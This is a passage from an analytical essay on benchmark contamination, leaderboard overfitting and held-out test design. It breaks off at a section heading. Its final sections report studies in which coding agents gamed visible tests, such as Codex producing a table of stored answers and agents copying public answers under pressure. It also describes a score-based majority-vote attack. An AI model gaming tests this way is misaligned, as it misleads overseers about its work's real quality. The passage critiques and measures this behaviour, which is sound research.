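Uneven drops can also mislead. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, leading models were within 30 points of each other on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro but spread across 70 points on the newer DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. VentureBeat suggests that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But nobody matched the difficulty of the two tests, and a much harder test can reduce a weak model's score to zero while a strong model still solves most tasks.

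Contamination also does not always cause a drop in score on new questions, because it does not always raise the score on the old ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on the questions of six tests. The contaminated model averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for a model trained on clean data. On one of the six, a mathematics competition called AMC23, both scored 77.5%.

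### Current models on altered tests

Recent studies still find that scores drop, but most of them alter old tasks or look for memorised text, rather than writing a private test matched to the public one as Zhang and colleagues did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

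The paper interprets these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign of overfitting. But there are only two models, their scores fell by similar amounts and their ranking stayed the same, so the altered tasks might just be harder. The evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model appeared to state rules found only in the hidden tests while it was working, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. This suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro was exposed to Terminal-Bench, but it doesn't explain the drop on MaxxBench.

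Some of the clearest evidence of memorisation comes from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Given a few solved GSM8K problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the test with their answers, reproducing 80.1% of the test set word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates each score with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, and across 20 tests it drops from first to last among four models. This penalty greatly overstates what the leak added, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. The 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of questions that ERNIE did not reproduce, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the reproduced ones. It may have partly memorised the rest too, so the leak could have added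 more than this 6-point difference, but a gain of 74 points is very unlikely.

Assistant models also show signs of memorisation. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed missing parts of existing test questions more often than missing parts of newly generated ones. This doesn't establish how much memorisation raised their scores.

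*BenchChecker* (2026) does estimate how much contamination affects scores on tests of bug fixing. It attributes losses of up to 11.8% of the original score to contamination among the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 55.9% on a harder test, Multi-SWE-bench. Entries that used the same model in different software had similar losses, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. The losses were larger on harder bugs, which the paper interprets as greater reliance on memory. Added difficulty would produce a similar pattern, since with a d of 0.35 a score of 60% loses about a quarter of its value and a score of 30% loses more than a third.

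### Carrying a pass mark over

Suppose a tester required 75% on the old ImageNet photographs and kept that mark for the new ones. Even the best classifier, which scored 82.9% on the old photographs, would fail with 72.2% on the new ones, although the classifiers have not become worse. The equivalent mark is about 63%, which is the new score that corresponds to an old score of 75% on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. For the other two selections of photographs, the equivalent marks would be about 72% and 77%.

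On GSM1k the same tester should keep the mark at 75%, because the evidence suggests its problems are about as hard as GSM8K's. Llama 3 8B Instruct passes GSM8K with 75.2% but fails GSM1k with 69.0%, and it should fail. If the tester lowered the mark by the average drop of 2 points, Phi-3 Mini would pass with 74.8%, but that average includes models fitted to GSM8K. It would be better to base any adjustment on models that show few signs of memorisation and score near the mark, such as Gemini Pro, whose scores suggest leaving the mark unchanged.

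The right mark is still 75%, not an equivalent mark, if the tester set it because users need that accuracy and the new photographs are closer to the users' own.

Repairs to a test raise the same problem. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks to correct faults. The revision changed the score of the paper's own model by 3 points and those of leading agents by up to 12. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that agents solved one revised programming task 5% of the time before the repair and 80% afterwards. On another, their success rate fell from 53% to 37% because the old version had accepted wrong answers.

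The repairs affect different agents by different amounts, so a pass mark from version 2.0 has no single equivalent in version 2.1. A tester can compare old and new results on the 61 tasks that did not change. For the full test, the tester needs to run the earlier agents again and set a new pass mark.

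## Repeated submissions to competition leaderboards

GSM1k and the new ImageNet photographs are held-out sets that researchers made years after developers had started tuning on the original test sets. Online competitions have both a public and a private test set from the first day. They also record every submission, so researchers can measure how far the public and private scores diverge as thousands of people tune to the public set.

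On Kaggle, the most widely used site for such competitions, the organiser usually splits the test cases at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants receive all the cases without the answers and don't know which part a case belongs to. Each time they submit predictions, Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score, on a live leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the final ranking.

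Entrants see their scores on the public set but never see the answers to either set. Because the split is random and the same server scores both sets, a gap between the two scores can come only from chance or from tuning to the public scores.

### The best of fifty versions

Choosing the version with the best public score creates a gap even if nobody memorises anything. Suppose an entrant submits 50 versions that are all equally good, with a true rate of 80%, and the public set has 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best public score should be about 9 points too high (8.5 by an exact binomial calculation). The same version should score about 80% on the private set.

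The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks quickly with the number of cases:

| Equally good versions | 100 public cases | 1,000 public cases | 10,000 public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 9 points | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

These figures assume that the versions succeed and fail independently. Versions of one system usually get many of the same cases right, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the excess is half as large.

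Real versions also differ in quality, so only part of the winning version's lead over the average version is luck. If the versions' true rates vary by about 4 points, as much as scores vary by chance on 100 cases, then half of the lead is real. On 10,000 cases, 99% of it would be real.

### Learning the answers from the scores

An entrant can inflate a public score much more by combining submissions according to their scores than by just keeping the best one. Suppose the public set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Without reading them, the entrant submits 500 sets of random guesses, each of which scores slightly above or below 50%. The entrant then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 500 sets are right slightly more than half the time on the public questions, and submits their majority vote. That vote should score about 71% on the public set and 50% on the private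 one.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and proposes a leaderboard that resists it. The attack depends on seeing the exact score of every submission, but an honest entrant has no use for most of those scores and mainly wants to know whether a new version is better.

### The Ladder

The Ladder shows an entrant a new score only when the submission beats the entrant's best displayed score by a set margin. It then rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a margin of 2 points, a run of six submissions might go like this:

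| Submission | Actual public score | Score needed for a change | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | None | 72% |
| 2 | 72.6% | Above 74% | 72% |
| 3 | 74.1% | Above 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 74.9% | Above 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 73.0% | Above 76% | 74% |
| 6 | 76.4% | Above 76% | 76% |

The entrant can't tell that the fourth version did better than the third or that the fifth did worse. This is a drawback, because the fourth version may be an improvement. But a difference of 0.8 points on 1,000 cases is too small to be sure of, so the entrant loses little reliable information.

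The majority-vote attack fails because nearly all the random submissions return the same displayed score. The attacker learns that these submissions did not beat the best previous one by 2 points, but can't tell which of them scored below 50%, so doesn't know which to reverse.

Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best version submitted so far, even if the entrant chooses each version in response to earlier scores. For k submissions and n cases, the error is at most of the order of:

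(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so going from 100 to 10,000 makes little difference. The number of cases matters far more. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 cases, and 44 points for 50 submissions on 100 cases, which is too loose to guarantee much. The Ladder may still work well on small sets, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

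### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, from *The reusable holdout* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), uses a gap tolerance to decide which of two scores the developer sees. The developer can examine the training data freely and asks about the held-out data through a program. For each question, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
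2. It adds a little random noise to the tolerance and checks whether the two answers differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the training answer, which the developer could have worked out alone.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set is used up.

With a tolerance of 4 points, four questions about a model's accuracy might go as follows:

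| Version | Training | Held-out | Difference | Noisy tolerance | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 79.5% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 81.0% (training) |
| B | 84.0% | 80.2% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 81.1% (held-out plus 0.9) |
| C | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 | 4.4 | 79.3% (held-out minus 0.7) |
| D | 83.0% | 80.6% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 83.0% (training) |

Versions A and D use none of the budget, although the answers the developer gets are slightly too high. The developer learns that version C is badly overfitted. Version B's difference is within 4 points, but the noise happened to lower the tolerance below that difference. Without noise, a developer could find the held-out score precisely by submitting versions with slightly different training scores and noting where the answer switches.

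Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be close to the true value for new data from the same source. The developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as only a limited number exceed the tolerance, so a developer who rarely overfits can use the set for a very long time.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary held-out set, the classifier scored about 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout, set to a tolerance of 0.04 and noise of about 0.01, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

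The 63% comes from selection alone. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes correlate with the label by more than one standard error, in the same direction, in both sets. These correlations average only 0.015 in size, but together they are enough to get 63% of the held-out labels right. Under Thresholdout, an attribute's training and held-out correlations rarely differ by more than 0.04, so the analyst mostly gets training values and learns almost nothing about the held-out set. The resulting classifier should score about 70% in training and 50% on the held-out data. That gap far exceeds the tolerance, so Thresholdout returns the held-out score.

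ARC Prize rejects a submission if the gap exceeds its tolerance. When a version exceeds Thresholdout's limit, the developer gets a more accurate score and can continue. This suits development, where the aim is to improve the next version. It suits a final pass mark less well, because a version within the limit gets its training score, which could be up to 4 points too high.

### Small gaps in 120 competitions

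Kaggle usually shows entrants their exact public scores, without either protection, so its records show what happens when people tune freely. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores of every submission in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The score was plain accuracy in 34 of these competitions, which allowed a more detailed analysis.

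The first comparison covered all the submissions in each competition. In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, private scores rose in step with public ones. The organisers of the other competition confirmed that its public/private split was not fully random.

They then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, this group's public and private scores differed by about 1 point at most. In one of these competitions, on predicting which insurance policy a customer would buy, public scores were about a point higher than private scores. In another, on recognising spoken words, they were slightly lower.

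Finally, they calculated how often a random split of the same cases would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But with nearly 200,000 cases, the test can detect differences too small to matter, and it also treats similar submissions as independent.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting was not a significant danger in these competitions, and question whether limiting test set reuse makes results more reliable. The first conclusion is well supported, but mainly for large test sets. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public cases. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high.

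Five accuracy competitions had clearly larger average gaps. One had the faulty split, one had 90 public cases, two had 100 and 209 private cases, and one had about 4,000 cases from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, which is reasonable in a study of adaptive overfitting because small test sets produce large gaps by chance. But most held-out sets for current AI systems are about that small. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks and GIM has 205 private questions, so the outliers are the closest comparison for people testing such systems. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases, but few of these benchmarks could have that many.

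### Short descriptions and little overfitting

A large test set limits how much luck can raise the best version's score, but it does not fully protect against entrants learning from exact scores. On a yes-or-no task with as many cases and submissions as the most popular competition, the majority vote of random guesses would have scored about 62% in public and 50% in private. The Kaggle entrants could have overfitted heavily but did not. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that successful strategies are simple to describe. After hundreds of experiments, a researcher may end up with a standard type of model and a few well-known settings. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test cases.

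They tested the idea with AI agents, because an agent can start again with no memory of earlier work. One agent, the explorer, tried to improve a model on each of eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. After each attempt it saw a score on a validation set, which served as the public set. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third, the reproducer, built a model from scratch using only that summary and the training data.

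In 38 of 41 comparisons, the reproducer's score was within 5% of the explorer's or better. The reproducer should have done worse if the explorer's success had depended on details of the validation set. A reproducer with no summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and a 16-token summary was enough for the reproducer to match its result. With 8 tokens, performance fell sharply.

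In a second experiment, which used a one-bit variant of the Ladder, the explorers saw only whether each version had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well on separate held-out data as explorers that saw full scores. Exact scores therefore seem to be of little use to an honest developer, which removes the main argument for showing them.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. In several tasks, they also made memorising easier by using smaller sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. In each of those 38 cases, reproducers given a summary of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

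This shows that a short summary doesn't carry over gains from memorised examples. It is weaker evidence about ordinary tuning, because these explorers often trained directly on the validation data. A margin of 5% is also too wide to detect how much chance raises the best version's score. For a score of 80%, the margin allows a drop of 4 points, but chance would raise the best score among 50 equally good versions tested on 5,000 cases by only about 1.3 points.

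A short description also doesn't prevent overfitting on a small set. Naming one version out of 50 takes less than six bits, far less than a 32-token summary can hold, yet choosing that version by its score on 100 cases adds about 9 points. Overfitting depends on how strongly the scores influence the developer's choices, relative to the number of cases. The agents' validation sets were much larger, with at least 5,000 examples each.

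### Eleven scenarios in AssetOpsBench

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge is at the other extreme. Its entrants improved AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. In one track they changed how the agent plans a task, and in the other how it carries out a given plan. All the agents used the same language model. The organisers scored submissions on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden scenarios about other types of equipment.

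| Track | Teams | Mean public score | Mean hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report that planning scores fell by 11.3 points between the public and hidden tests, which they interpret as systematic optimism in the public scores. They conclude that public execution scores did not predict hidden performance. The leader in the public execution ranking fell from 72.7 to 45.5 on the hidden test, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

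These changes look much less dramatic as counts out of 11 scenarios. The leader lost three and the other two teams gained two each. A score near 54 has a standard error of about 15 points, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 21 points. Averaging over 20 teams reduces this error less than it seems to, because they all faced the same scenarios. If any two teams' results have a correlation of 0.5, the average planning gap still has a standard error of about 15 points, which is larger than the 11.3-point fall.

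Picking the best-scoring of several submissions may also have contributed. The teams completed 234 submissions for the 33 entries that went on to the hidden scenarios, about seven per entry. On 11 scenarios, the best of seven equally good versions would score about 10 points too high if their results had a correlation of 0.75. But selection should have affected both tracks, and execution scores fell by only 1.4 points.

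The best clue to why planning scores fell is a submission whose code matched the organisers' starter template. Nobody had tuned it, and it scored 72.7 on the public scenarios, level with the leaders, but 54.5 on the hidden ones. The hidden planning scenarios were therefore probably harder, though an 18-point drop for a single submission is a difference of only two scenarios.

For the execution track, 13 teams are too few to show that public scores predict nothing. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, which rules out a strong positive link but not a moderate one. Either way, nobody should choose an agent by its score on 11 scenarios.

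The final ranking gave the public score a weight of 60% and the hidden score 30%. This formula would have rewarded any overfitting to the public test set, which defeats much of the purpose of a hidden phase. Ranking by private score alone, as Kaggle does, is better.

### Small gains in muscle ultrasound

Comparing single changes to one system can reveal more than comparing whole systems, because any difference in difficulty between the two test sets largely cancels out. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, does this with the records of one Kaggle entry, which measured the angle, length and thickness of muscle structures in 309 ultrasound images (103 public and 206 private). Its score, an average error, was 0.239 on the public images and 0.276 on the private ones.

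That gap of 0.037 is weak evidence of the effect of Kooklan's own tuning, because another entrant's published program, which Kooklan ran unchanged, had a gap of 0.034. Perhaps the private images were harder, or perhaps that program's author had tuned it to the same public scores.

The 65 single changes tell more. Kooklan checked whether each one moved the private score in the same direction as the public score:

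| Changes | Same direction on both sets |
|---|---|
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 23 of 29 |
| Public effect below 0.01 | 22 of 36 |
| Late-stage corrections, of any size | 9 of 20 |

Small effects were thus less reliable than large ones. 22 of 36 is slightly more than half, but tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in eight. The late-stage corrections failed more clearly. These were small adjustments, such as lengthening every measurement by a few percent, which Kooklan chose by hand from public scores. The ones in the final entry improved the public score by 0.0092, but that gain was luck, as they made the private score slightly worse, by 0.0003.

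A Ladder with a margin of 0.01 would have hidden that progress, since even the combined gain was too small to change the displayed score. Kooklan's estimate of the noise suggests a similar margin of 0.011 to 0.017. No reasonable margin would have prevented every mistake. Kooklan kept an older model for detecting muscle fibres because newer ones made the public score worse by 0.009 and 0.014, but the angles from the newer models would have improved the score on the private images.

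Entrants who choose submissions by public score can pick the wrong one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a 2026 Kaggle competition on reasoning puzzles in which one of Patel's submissions scored 86.0% on the private test set but only 84.4% on the public one, so it was not among those selected for the ranking. A model shared by another entrant had the best public score in the comparison, 85.6%, but scored 83.2% on the private set.

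Patel says the shared model overfitted the public set, but chance could explain the fall in its score. The whole test had about 500 problems, and if half were public, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 points. Entrants also discussed a default answer for one type of puzzle that raised the public score and lowered the private one, which is a clearer case of tuning.

### A difference in computing use

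A submission can behave differently on the public and private sets without a suspicious difference in score. In AIcrowd's White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, entrants write programs that analyse small, randomly generated neural networks within a limit on computation. The first phase used 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner noted that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

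The two sets come from the same random process, so a program that treats every network alike should show the same pattern on both. The program may recognise the public networks and handle them specially, for example by using stored results. The difference could also come from a fault in measuring the computation, and participants did report faults in the measuring software. The organisers neither confirmed nor rejected the suspicion.

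The organisers replied that public scores would not decide any prizes. After each phase, teams choose up to two submissions, and the organisers run these on newly generated networks. They will use enough networks to separate close results. Stored results for the public networks would not help a program on the new ones.

This is better than a gap tolerance because the organisers don't have to prove what any program was doing. It also deals with a weakness of the 50 private networks, which were no longer completely hidden because participants could evidently see some measurements from them during the competition. The solution is easy here because a computer can generate as many networks as the organisers want, whereas people had to write GSM1k's problems.

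### How many looks a held-out mark can bear

A tester who cannot generate new cases needs to know how many times developers can try for the same pass mark before a pass means little. Ahamie's hidden mark is 0.85. Suppose the tester wants a developer whose versions all have a true rate of 0.80 or less to have at most a 5% chance of ever passing. With 1,000 held-out cases, a version with a true rate of 0.80 has about a 2.6 in 100,000 chance of passing on one attempt, so the developer can submit nearly 1,900 different versions within the 5% limit.

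The number of looks this allows depends on what the developer learns from each one. Bertran and colleagues set their error limits by counting the possible sequences of feedback, and the same method works for a pass mark. If the tester says only "fail" and stops at the first pass, the developer will have seen only failures before each new look. Every version the developer would try is therefore fixed in advance, however carefully the developer responds to failure, and 1,900 versions allow 1,900 looks.

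Exact scores create many more possible histories. On 1,000 cases there are 850 scores below the mark, so there could be 850 different second versions and more than 700,000 different third ones. The tester has to allow for the possibility that the scores lead the developer to one that passes by luck. The guarantee then covers only two looks:

| What the developer learns after a failed look | 200 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases |
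|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the version failed | 1 look | 8 looks | About 1,900 looks |
| Also whether it beat the best so far | 1 look | 4 looks | 11 looks |
| The exact score | 1 look | 1 look | 2 looks |

These are worst-case figures for independent cases. The Kaggle results suggest that ordinary developers exploit exact scores far less than they could, so a set of 1,000 cases would probably stay reliable for well over two looks. But a tester can't verify that from the scores alone, and an automated agent told to maximise a score may not behave like an ordinary developer. Withholding the scores does little harm, since the agents in the one-bit experiment did just as well without them.

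With 100 cases, the mark of 0.85 doesn't meet the 5% standard even for one look. Submissions to ARC-AGI-1 received about 10,000 scores from a private set this small. A tester with so few cases should raise the mark and keep the set for a single final decision. With a larger set, the tester can fix the number of looks in advance and replace the cases once developers have used those looks, or sooner if anyone outside has seen the questions.

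## Coding agents that can see some of their tests

A coding agent usually sees much more than Kaggle entrants, who see only their scores on the public set. It can read the visible tests and their expected results, run them after every change and keep editing until they pass.

In each of the 30 tasks in *SpecBench*, the agent gets a written specification, an unfinished program and a visible test suite, and has to build a complete piece of software. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. A task has on average 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which mostly combine features.

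### A database that passes every visible test

In the database task, the program has to answer queries in SQL, the standard query language. Agents often write separate code for each command, and each piece works by itself. A hidden test may use several commands together, joining a table of employees to a table of departments, grouping the result by department and keeping only some of the groups. The query fails because the grouping code does not recognise the columns from the join. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

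*SpecBench* counts this 65-point gap as reward hacking. Under its definition, any positive gap means the agent has raised its visible score beyond its real compliance with the specification, and a gap of zero means no hacking.

The experiments covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which ran several models. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points under all three methods of choosing which version to improve next.

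Larger programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract gives 28), or about 8 points for each doubling. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The trend also depends on only eight tasks above 25,000 lines, however many times the agents attempted them.

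Giving the agents more steps did not reliably reduce the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew.

### Pass marks for a saturated visible suite

A visible suite is saturated when nearly every candidate passes it, and then only the hidden pass mark separates the candidates. Even a visible pass mark of 1.00 rejects only a few programs, for small mistakes, and still accepts the database that fails two-thirds of its hidden tests.

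When the visible score is 100%, a separate limit on the gap is also redundant. The gap is then the share of hidden tests the program fails, so allowing a gap of up to 15 points is the same as setting the hidden pass mark at 85%.

A pass mark on the visible tests can even favour the worse program. In the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept the table because it selected the candidate with the best visible score. With Ahamie's pass marks of 0.80 and 0.85, the table would pass the visible suite and the real compiler would fail it. Both would fail the hidden suite, which is the correct result because neither is a usable compiler.

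Limiting the gap without also setting a pass mark for the held-out tests would work badly here too. The unfinished compiler's gap is only 10 points, and a program that compiles nothing has a gap of zero.

For software with a definite specification, the natural pass mark for the hidden tests is 100%, because the reference solution passes them all. A tester who sets a lower mark should count how many failures it allows instead of relying on the percentage. The database task has 15 visible tests and 11 hidden ones, so a pass mark of 85% on the hidden tests allows one failure, and a mark of 95% allows none.

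### Inability or gaming

The held-out score is a sound basis for accepting or rejecting a program. Saying that the gap between the public and held-out scores measures reward hacking is a stronger claim, and much of the evidence in the paper is equally consistent with the agent being unable to write a correct program.

Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had larger gaps. Weaker models should do worse on combined features even if they try their best, because a program whose parts share information is harder to design than a set of separate parts. Larger programs should also be harder to get right, because their parts can conflict in more ways. If hidden tests are harder than visible ones, the gap also depends on the model's ability, as with the rebuilt ImageNet photo set.

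The paper's inspection of the programs supports this interpretation. Deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common. The paper describes the database with separate handlers as "not the agent deliberately reward hacking". *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes the gap more neutrally, as a difference in test outcomes rather than a direct observation of tampering or stored answers.

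*SpecBench* argues that the hidden tests add no requirements. The specification already requires the features to work together, and the reference solution passes both suites. The hidden tests are therefore fair, and a program that fails them has a real defect. This doesn't explain the defect, however. The agent may have stopped working once the visible tests passed, or it may have been unable to do better, since a reference solution doesn't prove that this agent could complete the task.

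The C compiler task in *SpecBench* gives a rough idea of how large a gap can be without any fitting to the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler's developers had checked it against a different suite. That compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

Almost all of that gap came from the 61 hidden tests, out of 299, that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler failed about 50 hidden tests, nearly all of them in this group. The 46 visible tests check individual features of the language and contain only valid programs. *SpecBench* interprets the result as reward hacking against the visible tests. A simpler description is that nobody noticed the compiler accepted invalid programs because nobody had tested it on any.

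An earlier version of the study, printed in the appendix, has a similar problem. Agents sped up small routines for graphics chips, and the hidden test measured how fast a whole model trained with the new routine. The study counted a result as hacking if the routine became faster but training did not, which happened in 73.8% of cases. But if a routine takes 5% of training time and an agent honestly makes it 1.3 times as fast, training speeds up by only about 1%, which ordinary variation between runs can easily hide.

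### Adding combined tests to the visible suite

*SpecBench* also describes an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite and kept the hidden suite the same. If an agent can combine features but has had no reason to, the new tests should lead it to do so.

This seems to have happened with the database, whose gap fell from 35 points to 9, or from about four hidden tests to one. The C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, which the paper attributes to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. The gap barely moved on several other tasks, and the paper concludes that those combinations were hard.

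Supporting that conclusion requires the visible scores as well as the gaps. Suppose an agent passes every visible test, each of which covers a single feature, but only 40% of the hidden tests, which combine features. The gap is 60 points. If the tester replaces half the visible tests with combined tests as hard as the hidden ones, the visible score should fall to 70% and the gap to 30 points. The gap should therefore shrink even if inability is its only cause. A gap that stays the same suggests that the agent passed the new visible tests but still failed similar hidden ones, or that the new tests were too few or too easy to lower the visible score.

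A third suite would give a clearer answer. The tester could hold back some single-feature tests that use different values from the visible ones. The fall from visible to hidden single-feature tests would then measure fitting to particular tests, and the further fall to combined tests would measure the difficulty of combining features. In the table, the visible and combined scores are real and the middle scores are assumptions about how the programs would do:

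| Program | Visible, single features | Hidden, single features (assumed) | Hidden, combined features | Fall from fitting | Fall from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate handlers | 100% | 98% | 35% | 2 points | 63 points |
| Compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 0% | 97 points | 0 points |

Both programs have a large total gap, but only the second does little beyond passing the tests it was fitted to. The third suite still would not show whether the agent that built the database could not combine the features or did not try.

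### A hidden set that differs only in the shortcut

A tester can also design the two sets so that honest work scores about the same on both. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small data-analysis tasks. In one of them, the agent has to predict a number for each record, and records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public set. The agent can predict from the measurements, as intended, or look up the average for that source. The hidden set contains only new sources, so looking up the average no longer helps.

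In another task the labels are set by coin toss, so no honest method has an expected accuracy above 50%. On this task, the median gap was 25 points for runs that two judge models classed as hacking and half a point for the other runs. Across all three tasks and seven agents, 57.1% of the judges' decisions were "hacking".

The judges saw the hidden scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat the agreement between gaps and verdicts as a consistency check, not independent proof. The design is still a better basis for attributing a gap to reward hacking, because the hidden set removes the shortcut without changing the difficulty of the legitimate part of the task. But the tester has to know the shortcut in advance, which is rarely possible for a compiler or a database.

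### More capable agents and more shortcuts

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Chasing the Public Score* that stronger agents take more shortcuts, which looks like the opposite of the trend in *SpecBench*. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks adapted mostly from Kaggle competitions. The agent writes a program that makes predictions. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The file of public cases includes the correct answers, but the agent can't see the private set.

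The team ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs in all. They counted a run as exploitative if a judge model found code that used the public answers as a shortcut, regardless of the gap between the public and held-out scores. They found 403 exploitative runs (462 in the paper's conclusion), with at least one on every task. In most of these runs, the program copied the public answers or trained on them.

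The rank correlation between agents' private performance and their rate of exploitation peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30. With 13 agents, the 95% interval for the 0.77 figure runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

Much of the correlation may come from differences between companies' models. OpenAI's four agents exploited the public answers in 61.0% of runs and Anthropic's five in 27.3%. The other four agents (three Llama models and DeepSeek R1) are older and account for about 15 of the 403 exploitative runs. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs, although its private performance was only slightly above the middle of the group. There is strong evidence that these newer agents exploit more than the older ones, but weaker evidence that exploitation rises steadily with ability.

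The simulated user's tone also mattered. The team varied it on three tasks with four agents, which gave 12 runs for each tone:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Urgent | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

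The rise from 3 runs to 9 is probably real, but the fall from 9 to 5 could easily be chance. The main experiment used the urgent tone, so its rates apply to an impatient user. Pressure did not raise the private score. A run ended when its public score was perfect, so an agent that copied the answers had no more rounds to improve its real method.

Telling the agents not to use the public answers for training, tuning or prediction cut exploitation from all 12 runs to one, but a similar warning in the experiments by Prasad and colleagues lowered the rate by only about 6 points.

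### How both trends can hold

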